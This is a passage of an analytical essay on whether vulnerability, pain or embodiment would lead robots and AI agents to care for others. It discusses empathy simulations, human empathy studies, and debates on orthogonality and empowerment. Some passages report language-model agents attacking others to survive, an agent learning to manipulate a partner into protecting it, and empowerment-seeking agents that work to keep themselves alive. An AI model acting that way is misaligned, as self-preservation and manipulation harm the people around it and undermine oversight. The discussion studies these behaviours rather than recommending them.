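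In the work closest to emotional contagion, by Watanabe and colleagues, a caregiver copied and exaggerated a robot's facial expressions. The robot learned to connect each expression with the internal state it had been in at the time, and later entered that state when it saw the expression on the caregiver's face. However, the researchers had defined the possible states and expressions in advance, and the robot's success in linking them doesn't show that any of the states felt like anything.

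| Step | What researchers have demonstrated | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pain system | A sensor that distinguishes a blow from a rub | Connecting the sensation to an emotional response |
| Mirror-like mapping | Matching observed actions to the robot's own | Matching another's pain to the robot's own |
| Emotional contagion | Entering a matching internal state on seeing a face | Catching another's pain |
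| Separating self from other | Distinguishing its own movements from another's | Distinguishing its own feelings from another's |
| Empathy and sympathy | Parts of the process, such as estimating emotions from expressions | Recalling its own pain when someone else is hurt, and acting to relieve theirs |

In 2014 Asada wrote that no model of the whole process existed. In 2019 he still called the step to moral behaviour "a story of fantasy", and listed most of the table's proposals about pain as technical problems to solve first.

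### Why a reflex isn't concern

Reflexes like those in Kuehn and Haddadin's arm protect the robot. They may also protect people, since an arm that yields in a collision does less harm. But a kitchen robot that jerked away from the hot rim of a pan it was carrying might spill boiling oil on the cook.

Asada's robot would go further and take the cook's pain into account. To decide how to help, it would remember what had relieved its own pain. He expects it to learn, for example, to rub the sore spot, because in people touch can block pain signals in the spinal cord. Rubbing helps a bruised shin but would make the cook's burn worse, so the robot would do better to rely on a first-aid manual than on its own memories.

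The robot would also need a reason to help. Asada says it will learn behaviour that avoids or reduces others' pain, but he doesn't say what would make *their* relief its goal. Without that goal, it could leave the kitchen instead of helping, just as the hospital robot stays away from the burns ward.

The last stage of Asada's scheme makes this problem clearer. Envy and schadenfreude (pleasure in someone else's misfortune) come after sympathy. They depend on even greater control over one's own emotions and on whether the other person belongs to one's own group. A robot that completed the whole programme could therefore be sorry for its owner and pleased when a rival got hurt. Researchers have to specify something else that determines which of these it feels, such as a goal that includes the other person's welfare. Experiments with simulated agents have begun to test such mechanisms.

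People with congenital insensitivity to pain can still respond with concern to others' suffering, so bodily pain may not be the right place to start. If concern depends instead on grief or loneliness, better artificial skin would not give a robot either.

### A new victim

Asada accepts that a robot capable of moral behaviour might be entitled to moral treatment. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks we would owe a machine consideration as soon as it could suffer, however it behaved. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He argues that nobody should risk a huge and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons, and that we have no theory of consciousness good enough to estimate the risk. Conscious machines could also come to far outnumber people.

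He gives four conditions that a being must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the pain as its own. It must have states that it wants to end. It must also be unable to recognise these states as representations that its own system has produced. He calls this last condition transparency, because we look through our experiences like a clean window, without noticing the glass. Kuehn and Haddadin's arm gives no sign of meeting even the first condition.

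Metzinger also warns that artificial suffering could become profitable, because it might give a machine a motive that works in many situations and that the machine cannot remove. Such a motive is uncomfortably close to what advocates of vulnerable machines want pain to provide.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error. It describes him as arguing that conscious machines would bring about an explosion of human-like suffering. But Metzinger says we don't know whether machines will ever be conscious, and that if they do suffer, it may be in ways we can't imagine. His case depends on the risk, so a critic would have to show either that the risk is negligible or that the drawbacks of a ban would be too great.

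A more promising reply is that a machine could have the useful functions of pain without the suffering. Metzinger discusses a suggestion by Agarwal and Edelman (2020) that removes only transparency. The machine would still model itself and avoid bad states, but it would be aware of those states as representations and so would not be caught up in them. Agarwal and Edelman admit that this would take extra computation and might make the machine less efficient. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether pain could regulate behaviour without suffering.

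Pain asymbolia partly supports those doubts. Patients who don't mind pain also stop protecting themselves, and one held a lit match until it had almost burned her fingers. In people, the unpleasantness of pain seems to provide much of the protection. But a robot arm can pull away from boiling water, presumably without feeling anything, so engineers can get at least some of that protection by other means.

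Advocates of artificial pain therefore face a dilemma. If pain that a robot doesn't feel is enough to make it care about people, then caring doesn't require suffering, which defeats the argument that AI cannot care because it cannot suffer. If unfelt pain isn't enough, advocates can make a robot that cares only by making one that suffers.

They might accept the second outcome and point out that parents have children knowing the children will sometimes suffer. But parents usually hope their child's life will be good for the child. A robot made to suffer so that it treats people well would suffer for our benefit, and its manufacturer could make a million copies of it.

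They could also say that unfelt pain is enough for good conduct, but only felt pain makes a robot care about someone for his own sake. That may be true, but then safety can't be the reason to give robots felt pain. If a robot without feelings would reliably cool the cook's burn and call a doctor, making it suffer would not protect him any better.

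## Do agents that can be harmed learn to help each other?

Researchers can use simulations, rather than a robot that suffers, to test whether vulnerability leads agents to help each other. They simulate agents that die unless they eat, let the agents learn by trial and error, and see whether the agents feed each other.

The simplest task in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) is based on the primatologist Frans de Waal's work with capuchin monkeys. De Waal had found that when a mesh separated two monkeys and only one could reach food, that monkey would share it. In the simulation, a "possessor" has food and a "partner" has none and can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The possessor can restore its own energy by eating or the partner's by passing the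 food. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps, the simulation restarts.

Two other tasks let agents move. In the grid task, the partner is stuck at one end of a row of five positions and the food is at the other, so the possessor has to carry it across. In the field task, both agents can walk around, collect food, eat it and share it. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and it dies if its energy reaches −1 before its partner brings food. Each agent also has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that leaves it in this state.

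Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 runs of each. In the "none" condition, an agent regulates only its own energy. In the "cognitive" condition it also receives the partner's energy level as information. In the "affective" condition it doesn't get this information, but its drive becomes

*D* = *D*ₛₑₗf + *wD*ₚₐᵣₜₙₑᵣ,

with *w* set to 0.5, so that the partner's need counts half as much as its own. This is homeostatic coupling. The "full" condition combines the coupling with the information.

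In all three tasks, only the coupled agents reliably learned to help. In one field run, an agent fetched food for a partner that could no longer move, and the partner started moving again. Agents that could see a partner's hunger but weren't coupled to it let the partner starve.

### When does passing the food pay?

A one-step calculation shows why. In the food-sharing task, the drive is the negative logarithm of a state's desirability, which is 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low energy. The drive is therefore −ln 0.95 = 0.051 when energy is high and −ln 0.05 = 2.996 when it is low. Suppose the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low. If the possessor passes the food, its own energy has a 0.1 chance of dropping, so its expected drive is 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996 = 0.346.

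| Choice | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total with no coupling | Total with *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.051 | 1.549 |
| Pass | 0.346 | 0.051 | 0.346 | 0.371 |

The agent's reward is the fall in its drive, so it should choose the option with the lower total. Without coupling, it should eat, even if it knows that its partner is hungry. With *w* at 0.5, it should pass. Passing is better whenever *w* is greater than 0.1, the chance that missing a meal will leave the agent hungry. If that chance were 0.6, a *w* of 0.5 would be too low to make passing the better choice.

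If both agents are hungry, the possessor feeds itself first because eating gives a lower total (1.549) than passing (3.021). It would put the partner first only if *w* were greater than 1.

The calculation also helps explain a difference between the affective and full conditions. A well-fed agent that holds the food but can't see its partner's energy should pass the food if it thinks the chance that the partner is hungry is above about 11%. Agents in the affective condition passed food very often, including when the partner didn't need it. Agents in the full condition were more likely to pass it when the partner was hungry.

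### Reading the partner's state

In these experiments, the simulation gave the possessor the partner's true energy level. Animals have to infer it from signs such as facial expressions. In their 2025 version, Yoshida and Man gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor trained a decoder on its own expressions and energy levels, then used it to estimate the partner's energy. This worked because both agents turned energy into expressions in the same way.

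The table shows how many steps passed in the grid task before one of the agents died, with 95% confidence intervals. Where Yoshida and Man tested two versions of a condition, it gives the result for the version that lasted longer.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Affective | 2147 ± 558 | 1628 ± 795 |
| Full | 2812 ± 368 | 1182 ± 791 |

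In this task, an agent loses 0.003 energy per step and dies when its energy reaches −1. A partner that started at its set point of 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps, so possessors in the cognitive condition seem to have given almost no help. The intervals for the affective and full conditions overlap, so the extra benefit of seeing the partner's state is less certain than the benefit of coupling.

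Yoshida and Man did not expect agents with untrained decoders to help at all, but they did. They suggest that this has to do with energy being a continuous quantity in this task, since such agents didn't help in the food-sharing task.

The decoder gives the bodily view some support. An agent with internal states can use them to learn what another agent's expression means, and in the full condition this training more than doubled how long the pair survived. But a programmer could also train a decoder on records of other agents, and the decoder only estimates how hungry the possessor's partner is, without making the possessor feed that partner.

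These are toy worlds with two agents and a few actions. Man also works for a company called Feeling Machines, so he may have a commercial interest in the approach.

### What coupling needs

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026), an independent engineer, has since reproduced the main result in an even simpler system. The agents plan ahead but don't learn, and they judge each plan only by its predicted effect on their own internal state. In a corridor task, an uncoupled agent fetched food and ate it, while a coupled one carried it to its partner. The coupled agent ended with less energy than the uncoupled one (0.605 versus 0.745), and its partner ended with more (0.27 versus 0.02). When Sanyal removed the coupling, or fed it the wrong energy level for the partner, the helping stopped.

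How much coupling an agent needs in order to help depends on its circumstances. In Sanyal's version of the food-sharing task, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it at a coupling weight of about 0.91. In the corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough when moving and staying alive used little energy. When moving and staying alive used more energy, no weight up to 1 led the agent to rescue its partner.

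Sanyal points out that in his uncoupled agents, information about the partner could not affect which action they chose. The result therefore doesn't rule out that observation could lead to helping in a richer system. The same is true of Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task, where the rules make eating the best choice for an uncoupled agent before any learning begins.

In both studies, the designer built in the coupling. A defender of the bodily view can reply that evolution built it into animals, which could starve. Human concern may have arisen that way, but the coupling itself is a term in an equation that doesn't require a biological body.

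The helper doesn't need to be vulnerable either. If the possessor could never go hungry, its own drive would be the same whatever it did, and it would pass the food for any *w* above zero. It would also feed a hungry partner in situations where a hungry possessor would eat first. In this model, the possessor helps because its partner can go hungry. Being able to go hungry itself gives it a reason to eat the food instead.

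Agents with no bodies behave similarly. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent weights its partner's points by λ and its own by 1 − λ. If it expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3(1 − λ) + 3λ = 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so in a single round it should cooperate if λ is greater than 0.4.

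These agents did not have to maintain their energy and could not die, but they kept cooperating when each gave enough weight to the other's points. When they gave those points no weight (λ = 0), getting better at predicting the partner did not produce cooperation. If one agent cared much more than its partner, in the limited sense of giving weight to the other's points, the partner systematically exploited it.

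### Can vulnerability lead to helping by itself?

The field task gave uncoupled agents a selfish reason to help, because either might later need rescuing, but they didn't learn to. However, the training gave very little weight to the distant future. A benefit 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one, and an agent could expect an accident only about once every 2,000 steps. The experiment therefore hardly tests Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument that looking after others benefits the helper over long periods. Albarracin and colleagues found that agents that planned further ahead cooperated much more often with a partner that returned favours.

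Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation in which an agent seems to help a pet without having any explicit goal of doing so. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) propose that animals don't ultimately aim at rewards such as food. They aim to keep doing varied things and getting into varied situations, and they need food to carry on. This is the maximum occupancy principle. At each step the agent scores

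α*H*(actions) + β*H*(next states),

where α and β are weights and *H* is entropy, a measure of variety. If there are *n* equally likely possibilities, *H* is ln *n*. A dead agent has one possible action and one possible state for ever, and ln 1 = 0, so the agent avoids death without any separate reward for surviving.

In the "agent-and-pet" task, the agent can press a lever that opens or closes a fence. The pet moves at random but can't cross the fence when it is closed. If the pet has nine possible next positions in the open and six beside the closed fence, its entropy is ln 9 = 2.20 in the open and ln 6 = 1.79 beside the fence. The agent's state includes the pet's location, so opening the fence raises the agent's score. But using the lever also adds variety to the agent's actions, so the agent gives up some of that variety by leaving the fence open. With α at 1, the fence was open about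 half the time when β was 0 and nearly all the time when β was 1.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the pet's freedom affects the score only because they made its location part of the agent's state and gave β a positive value, which is much like adding the partner's drive to an agent's own. The agent also doesn't value anything that matters to the pet in particular. A ball blowing in the wind would affect the score in the same way, and the agent would leave the fence open even if the pet were ill and needed to stay in. The trade-off doesn't involve hunger or danger either, so it is poor evidence that vulnerability produces care.

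Other experiments put language models in control of agents that can die. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave such agents no instruction to survive and let them move around a simulated landscape, where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill one another for energy. Some agents often shared energy when food was plentiful. The researchers then placed two agents side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3%. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

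These are old models, and every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials for each. Still, every agent faced the same threat of death, so vulnerability can't explain why one model attacked and another shared. The difference presumably comes from what the models learned in training.

A vulnerable agent may also learn to get help without learning to give it. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built an agent whose body wears out. The agent learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it, and it chooses its words based on how the partner's response will affect its own remaining life.

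### Is lowering one's own drive caring?

*Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defines altruism by its ultimate goal, which must be to benefit the other person and not oneself. A coupled agent doesn't necessarily fail this test just because it always acts to lower its own drive. A nurse may feel better when the cook's pain stops without having helped him for that reason. The agent's drive includes its partner's hunger, so we need to know whether the agent would settle for lowering its drive in a way that left the partner hungry.

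Batson's experiments tested the same question in people, who could take a shock victim's place or, in some cases, leave. In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), he and his colleagues tested 44 female students and increased some students' concern for the victim by telling them that the victim's values and interests were like their own.

Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* reports that 18% of students with low concern helped when they could leave, and nearly two-thirds helped when they couldn't. Among students with high concern, 91% helped when they could leave and 82% when they couldn't. With about 11 students in each group, the gap between 91% and 82% is one person. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a 1983 study found a similar contrast between people who mainly felt distress and people who mainly felt concern. The distressed people were more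 likely to help when they would otherwise have to keep watching.

Yoshida and Man's agents could not escape, because the simulation added the partner's drive to their own wherever they went. Suppose the well-fed possessor could also use its turn to turn away, which would remove the partner's drive from the sum. Its expected total would be 0.346, slightly less than the 0.371 it gets by passing the food, so it should turn away. On later turns it could eat while its partner starved. Such an agent would behave like the students with low concern. That fits Yoshida and Man's introduction, where they write that the suffering of others causes us personal distress and makes us feel compelled to help.

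A designer could change this by having the agent remember that its partner was hungry. The agent would then continue to take that hunger into account after turning away, until it had reason to think the partner had eaten. It would gain nothing by leaving, so it would behave like the students with high concern.

Batson's critics argue that his concerned students may still have been avoiding bad memories. A programmer can rule out such hidden motives in a simulated agent, because everything that affects its drive is in the code. An agent with this kind of memory would meet Batson and Shaw's definition about as well as a simple program can, although this wouldn't show that it felt anything for its partner. The change would improve how the agent keeps track of its partner's needs without making its own body easier to harm.

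## Would a robot care about beings with bodies unlike its own?

Yoshida and Man gave their two agents the same kind of body, so each could learn what the other's expressions meant by studying its own. A robot that looked after people would not have this advantage, because it would run on a battery while people need food, water, air and sleep. Several experiments have measured how people respond to others whose bodies look or work differently from their own.

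### Other people's skin

In 2009 Xiaojing Xu and colleagues scanned 17 Chinese and 16 white students in Beijing while they watched clips of Chinese and white faces. In some clips a needle went into the cheek, and in others a cotton bud touched it. In both groups, part of the cingulate cortex responded more to the needle when the person in the clip was of the viewer's own race.

Avenanti, Sirigu and Aglioti (2010), in *Racial bias reduces empathic sensorimotor resonance with other-race pain*, used magnetic pulses to measure how easily the brain could activate a person's hand muscles. Watching a needle enter someone's hand usually makes the same muscle in the observer's hand harder to activate. Black and white participants both reacted this way to hands of their own race, but not to hands of the other race. The difference was greater in people with more implicit racial bias, who more readily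 associated their own race with good things and the other with bad.

When the researchers showed violet hands, participants' muscles reacted again. Nobody has violet skin, so if unfamiliarity alone weakened the response, these hands should have produced the weakest one. According to National Geographic's *Racial bias weakens our ability to feel someone else's pain*, Avenanti thinks empathy is the default and racial bias disrupts it.

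A later experiment gave a different result. Azevedo, Macaluso and colleagues, in *Their pain is not Our pain*, showed similar films to 27 people in a scanner and measured their pupils. The pupils widened most when the needle entered a hand of the participant's own race, less for the other race, and least for violet hands. This pattern is consistent with unfamiliarity reducing empathy. The two experiments may disagree because they measured different responses, but together they don't show whether people feel less empathy for unfamiliar bodies.

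Participants with more implicit bias also had a larger difference between their left anterior insula's responses to own-race and other-race pain (*r* = 0.58). With 27 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.79. Azevedo and colleagues chose this part of the insula because it had responded more to own-race hands than to the others, so the average difference they found there is probably exaggerated. Participants' ratings of how much each needle hurt didn't depend on the colour of the hand. People can therefore respond less to someone's pain while judging it to be just as bad.

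### The same body on the wrong team

A rival football fan has the same kind of body as a fellow fan. In *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences* (Hein, Silani and colleagues, 2010), football fans watched a fan of their own team or of a rival team suffer pain. They could then reduce his pain by taking some themselves, or watch a football video instead. When he supported their own team, the strength of their anterior insula's response to his suffering and the concern they said they had felt best predicted whether they helped. When he supported the rival team, a low opinion of him and activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, predicted that they would not help.

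Montalan, Lelard and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Investigation of the Influence of Social Categorization on Empathy for Pain*, sorted people into two arbitrary groups and asked them to judge the pain in pictures of injured hands and feet. The sorting alone biased them towards their own group.

Researchers have also tried to change racial bias by putting people of different races on the same team. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes a 2012 study by Feng Sheng and Shihui Han, which found that an early electrical response in the brain to faces in pain was stronger when the face was of the participant's own race. The response to other-race faces increased when those people joined the participant's team, and also when participants paid attention to what the other person felt. In *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group*, Shen,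 Hu and colleagues (2018) found that team membership also affected the racial bias measured with brain scans.

However, Contreras-Huerta, Baker and colleagues (2013), in *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain*, put people in mixed-race teams and found no such effect. Participants clearly preferred their own team, but their brains still responded more to the pain of people of their own race, whichever team those people were on. A few minutes on a team may not be enough to undo a lifetime's habits. Xiangyu Zuo and Han (2013) found that the brains of Chinese people who had lived for a long time in Western countries responded about equally to Asian and white people in pain.

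The brain findings are also less consistent than the individual studies suggest. *Ethnicity, minority status, and inter-group bias*, a meta-analysis of brain scans, found stronger responses to people's own ethnic group in a parietal region and a region near the midline, but not in the insula or anterior cingulate. This gives the pain studies little support, though it doesn't refute them, because the meta-analysis combined several kinds of task.

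The football study is the clearest evidence that group membership can reduce helping when bodies don't differ. The effects of body and group are harder to separate in the race studies, because skin colour is both a bodily feature and a sign of group membership. Neither kind of study compares bodies that work differently.

### When a soft touch hurts

Claus Lamm, Andrew Meltzoff and Jean Decety (2010) asked people in a scanner to empathise with patients who felt no pain from surgical procedures but did feel pain from a soft touch. Participants who relied on their own reactions would have misjudged both cases.

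When a soft touch hurt the patient, the same areas of the participants' brains responded as when an ordinary person was in pain. When a procedure would have hurt the participant but not the patient, regions involved in telling oneself from others and controlling one's responses became more active. The participants seem to have used what they knew about the patients to correct their first reaction.

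This is good evidence that empathy doesn't require a body that reacts in the same way. But the participants had all felt pain, so they only had to connect a familiar feeling with an unfamiliar cause, while a robot might be unfamiliar with both.

### Reading thirst from a battery gauge

Yoshida and Man made their agents all express hunger in the same way because they were modelling animals of one species. A robot that interpreted people's expressions as if they were its own would be treating people as robots.

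For example, suppose a robot slows down as its battery runs out. Its speed is 1 + *s*, where *s* is 0 at full charge and −1 when the battery is flat, so it learns to estimate another's state as speed − 1. When it sees a cook asleep in a chair, with a speed of 0, it estimates his state as −1 and his drive as (−1)² = 1. With a coupling weight of 0.5, this adds 0.5 to the robot's own drive. If the robot wakes him and he starts walking at full speed, the estimate of his state rises to 0 and the robot gains 0.5 in reward. It loses 0.5 if he dozes off again, so it would learn to keep him awake. But if he has an asthma attack and hurries across the kitchen for his inhaler, the robot estimates his state as 0, the same as a full charge.

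Some mistakes would do less harm. If a decoder always estimated the partner's energy shortage at half its true size, the estimated drive would be a quarter of the true one, but it would still fall whenever the partner ate. This may partly explain why Yoshida and Man's agents sometimes helped even with untrained decoders. The danger is greatest when the robot connects a sign with the wrong need, or has no similar need.

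A robot that judged human needs by its own could misjudge them. It can often wait an hour to recharge a low battery, but a person who can't breathe has only minutes. Its worn joints get steadily worse until a mechanic replaces them. If it treated a widow's grief the same way, it might try to find her a new husband, or expect her never to recover by herself.

A designer could correct these mistakes without changing the robot's body. Yoshida and Man train the decoder to reduce the average squared difference between its estimate and the agent's true state. The same method would work with people, with their faces, movements and words as input and their own reports of how they feel as the correct answers. If the cook said he had been happy asleep, the robot would learn to leave him alone. Tronto likewise tells carers to listen, and Danziger's patients judged injuries well from descriptions.

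Babies and unconscious patients can't report how they feel, and a proud cook may say his hand is fine when it hurts. So the robot would also need medical measurements and the judgement of people who know the patient. But once it had learned from all this, its own battery and joints would add very little to its understanding of people.

Better decoding wouldn't change the weight that the robot gives to another's need, but Yoshida and Man's equation doesn't reduce this weight when the partner has a different body. A robot would favour other robots only if its design or training led it to. Christov-Moore and colleagues' mortal agent might favour them, since it values reliable partners and could easily find other robots more reliable than people.

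### Bloom's case against empathy

If human empathy is uneven, engineers might do better not to copy it. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that affective empathy is a bad moral guide. He compares it to a spotlight that shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark, and says we tend to point it at people who are attractive or like ourselves. He prefers "rational compassion", which means caring about people without sharing their feelings, and working out what would help most.

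Empathy also doesn't reliably increase with the number of people who need help. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) asked people to contribute to treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. People gave more to the single child than to the group when they saw names and photographs, but gave similar amounts when they didn't.

Bloom also uses a 1995 experiment by Batson and his colleagues about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness. Participants could move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who needed treatment more. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

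This experiment challenges Bloom's argument because Batson tried to increase empathic concern, the part of empathy that Bloom wants to keep. The result suggests that compassion can be as biased as shared feeling. Bloom can reply that *rational* compassion would also consider the other children. But then the reasoning corrects the bias, and it might do the same for someone who shares Sheri's feelings.

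Other critics think people have more control over their empathy than Bloom allows. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) found that people felt less for many victims than for one only when they expected to be asked for a donation. They may have held back their feelings to avoid the cost of helping. The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues in *The War for Kindness* (2019) that people can widen their empathy with practice.

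Empathy may also be what gets people to help at all. In Hein's experiment, the fans whose insulas responded most to a fellow fan's pain were the most willing to take some of it themselves. Someone who had only reasoned that he ought to help might still choose not to. This is a good reason for humans not to give up empathy, although the training studies by Singer and her colleagues suggest that compassion can also make people generous.

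Bloom's objections to empathy are less of a problem for a machine, because its designer can choose how it adds up others' needs. With homeostatic coupling, eight equally hungry partners add eight times as much to an agent's drive as one does. If the designer copied human empathy more closely, so that a photograph or a familiar face gave a partner's needs more weight, the machine would be worse at taking numbers into account. A model that learned whom to help from records of human charity might pick up the same bias.

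### Starlings, toads and crying robots

Other animals may also care for beings with bodies very different from their own. The primatologist Frans de Waal describes Kuni, a bonobo at Twycross Zoo in England, who found a stunned starling. She climbed a tree with it, carefully spread its wings, and threw it into the air. This would have harmed another bonobo, but it made sense for a bird. This is a single anecdote, and Kuni may have been playing. If she was trying to help, she was relying on what she had seen birds do, since she had no wings.

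Likeness still affects how much people care about other species. In 2019 Aurélien Miralles and colleagues showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs of living things, and asked which they understood better or would rather save. The more distantly a species was related to us, the less often people chose it. Yet people also help distantly related animals such as toads, which volunteers in Britain carry across busy roads in buckets every spring.

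People are sometimes reluctant to mistreat even machines. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes experiments in which Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University asked people to shake a robot. They felt guiltier if it made pitiful sounds or widened its eyes. When she let them choose between shaking the robot and doing a boring task, most were happy to shake a silent robot but chose the task once it began to cry. Another study found that people were more reluctant to hit a robot with a hammer if they had heard a story about its personality.

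People's sympathy for robots is unreliable. In 2015, someone in Philadelphia tore the head and arms off hitchBOT, a child-sized robot, about 300 miles into its attempt to hitchhike across the United States. The neuroscientist Agnieszka Wykowska suggests that people may ostracise robots because they see them as an out-group. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a review, asks whether time with robots could make people's empathy more resilient.

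Wieringa's participants needed a sign of distress that they recognised, but they didn't need the robot to have a body like theirs or, presumably, to feel anything. They were kind to the robot that cried like a person and rough with the one that made no sound. A robot that learned about suffering only from people who cry out might make the same mistake with a patient who lies still and says nothing.

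## Would AI with a body come to share human values?

A robot could learn from patients and doctors what people need, but somebody would still have to make it care. Some authors, however, expect a robot to develop much of this concern by itself. They think human morality grew out of living in a body among other beings, so a machine that lived the same way would develop a similar morality.

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, hopes that AI with a body would come to share human values because all embodied beings face conditions such as limited resources. Christov-Moore and colleagues (October 2025, revised February 2026) base the same hope on mortality.

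### Can intelligence go with any goal?

Cruz, a philosopher, replies to the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding the means to an end, and that skill doesn't determine which end to pursue. A machine much more intelligent than any person might have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. Bostrom adds that machines with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, so the sand-counting machine could come into conflict with us.

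Cruz accepts that such a machine is logically possible but thinks we are unlikely to build one. He argues that general intelligence needs a body, because thinking depends on constant feedback from the body and its surroundings. Even a leech's nervous system produces proper swimming signals only when it gets normal feedback from water. A being with a body faces three conditions that Cruz regards as the foundations of morality. Resources are finite, so its goals may clash with others' goals. It needs to cooperate to flourish fully. It also lives among tools, knowledge and customs that others have built, so it has to fit in with them.

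Cruz's argument doesn't require a body that can be damaged, because he counts an AI in a virtual world as embodied if it perceives and thinks as though it had a body. Language models have also become good at many kinds of open-ended work since 2019 without a body to look after, which further weakens the claim about bodies.

Cruz also replies to Bostrom that a mind with goals too far from ours wouldn't seem intelligent to us. He ranks dogs second only to humans in open-ended intelligence, ahead of bonobos and dolphins, because dogs fit so well into human social life. But a machine that seized the power grid to count sand would be just as dangerous if we refused to call it intelligent. The example of dogs doesn't support him much either, because wolves have similar bodies and also have to find food and cooperate, yet few people would trust one alone with a baby. As Cruz acknowledges, dogs are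 the product of massive artificial selection, which suggests that breeding for life with people matters more than having a body.

### The same problems, different answers

Cruz says that two agents who need the same resource may fight, deceive each other, divide the resource, or change their goals. Each of these responses requires an agent to take the other into account, and so raises questions of fairness, reciprocity and retribution. However, an agent can take another into account without caring about it, as a burglar does when he waits for the owner of a house to fall asleep.

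Competition for scarce resources can make groups hostile, while the need to cooperate can make them friendlier. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma, split them into two groups, and had them compete for prizes only one group could win. The groups burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. They became friendlier after the researchers gave them problems they had to solve together, such as a failed water supply. The adults had encouraged the rivalry, and in an earlier attempt the boys had refused to turn on each other, so the experiment doesn't show that scarcity always leads to conflict. But it does suggest that peace depends on how much the parties need each other, and a machine that could mine, build and repair without human help would need us very little.

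People with nearly identical bodies also disagree about values. Two doctors who have watched a parent die in pain may disagree about whether a doctor should ever help a patient to die. Cruz can accept this, because he claims only that the values of AI systems would probably vary no more than human values do. But human values include those of tyrants who let millions starve, which makes his claim less reassuring. A powerful AI with those values might also be harder to stop than a tyrant, because it might not grow old or need soldiers who could refuse its orders.

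### From staying alive to keeping options open

Christov-Moore and colleagues try to derive concern for others from an agent's concern for itself. They begin with integrity, an agent's ability to avoid terminal states such as death. The more easily changes to an agent threaten its integrity, the more vulnerable it is. Bodies wear out and run down, so a mortal agent has to spend energy maintaining itself. It can't foresee everything it will need, so it benefits from maximizing its empowerment, or control over its future.

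Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv gave empowerment a mathematical definition in 2005, and Polani is one of Christov-Moore's co-authors. It can be written as

empowerment = max [*H*(result) − *H*(result given the action)].

*H* is entropy, the measure of variety used in the experiment with the pet and the fence. It is measured here in bits, so *n* equally likely results have an entropy of log₂ *n*. The first term measures how varied the results of the agent's actions are, and the second subtracts the variety that the agent doesn't control. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions.

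Suppose a kitchen robot can choose between two rooms, and a cook is working nearby.

| What the cook does | The robot's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Keeps out of the way | 1 bit |
| Makes it end up in the wrong room one time in ten | 0.53 bits |
| Pushes it into a random room, whatever it chooses | 0 bits |
| Keeps out of the way and unlocks two more rooms | 2 bits |

A broken robot has an empowerment of 0, because all its actions have the same result. An agent that seeks empowerment should therefore try to survive, and in simulations it does. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes an agent that avoided dying in a world of blocks, although it received no penalty for death. It bridged a stream of lava, and when lava spread across its world, it built an island or dug tunnels.

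This shows that seeking empowerment can keep an agent alive. Christov-Moore and colleagues need the reverse, that trying to stay alive leads an agent to seek empowerment. The experiment can't show this because the programmers gave the agent the goal of seeking empowerment. Barnacles are mortal too, yet they survive while spending their adult lives fixed to one spot. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect the link mainly in open-ended environments and over long periods, which is plausible, since a barnacle can't move if its rock dries out. But seeking empowerment can also distract an agent from anything useful. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such an agent might fixate on a switch because it has many settings.

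### Other people's options

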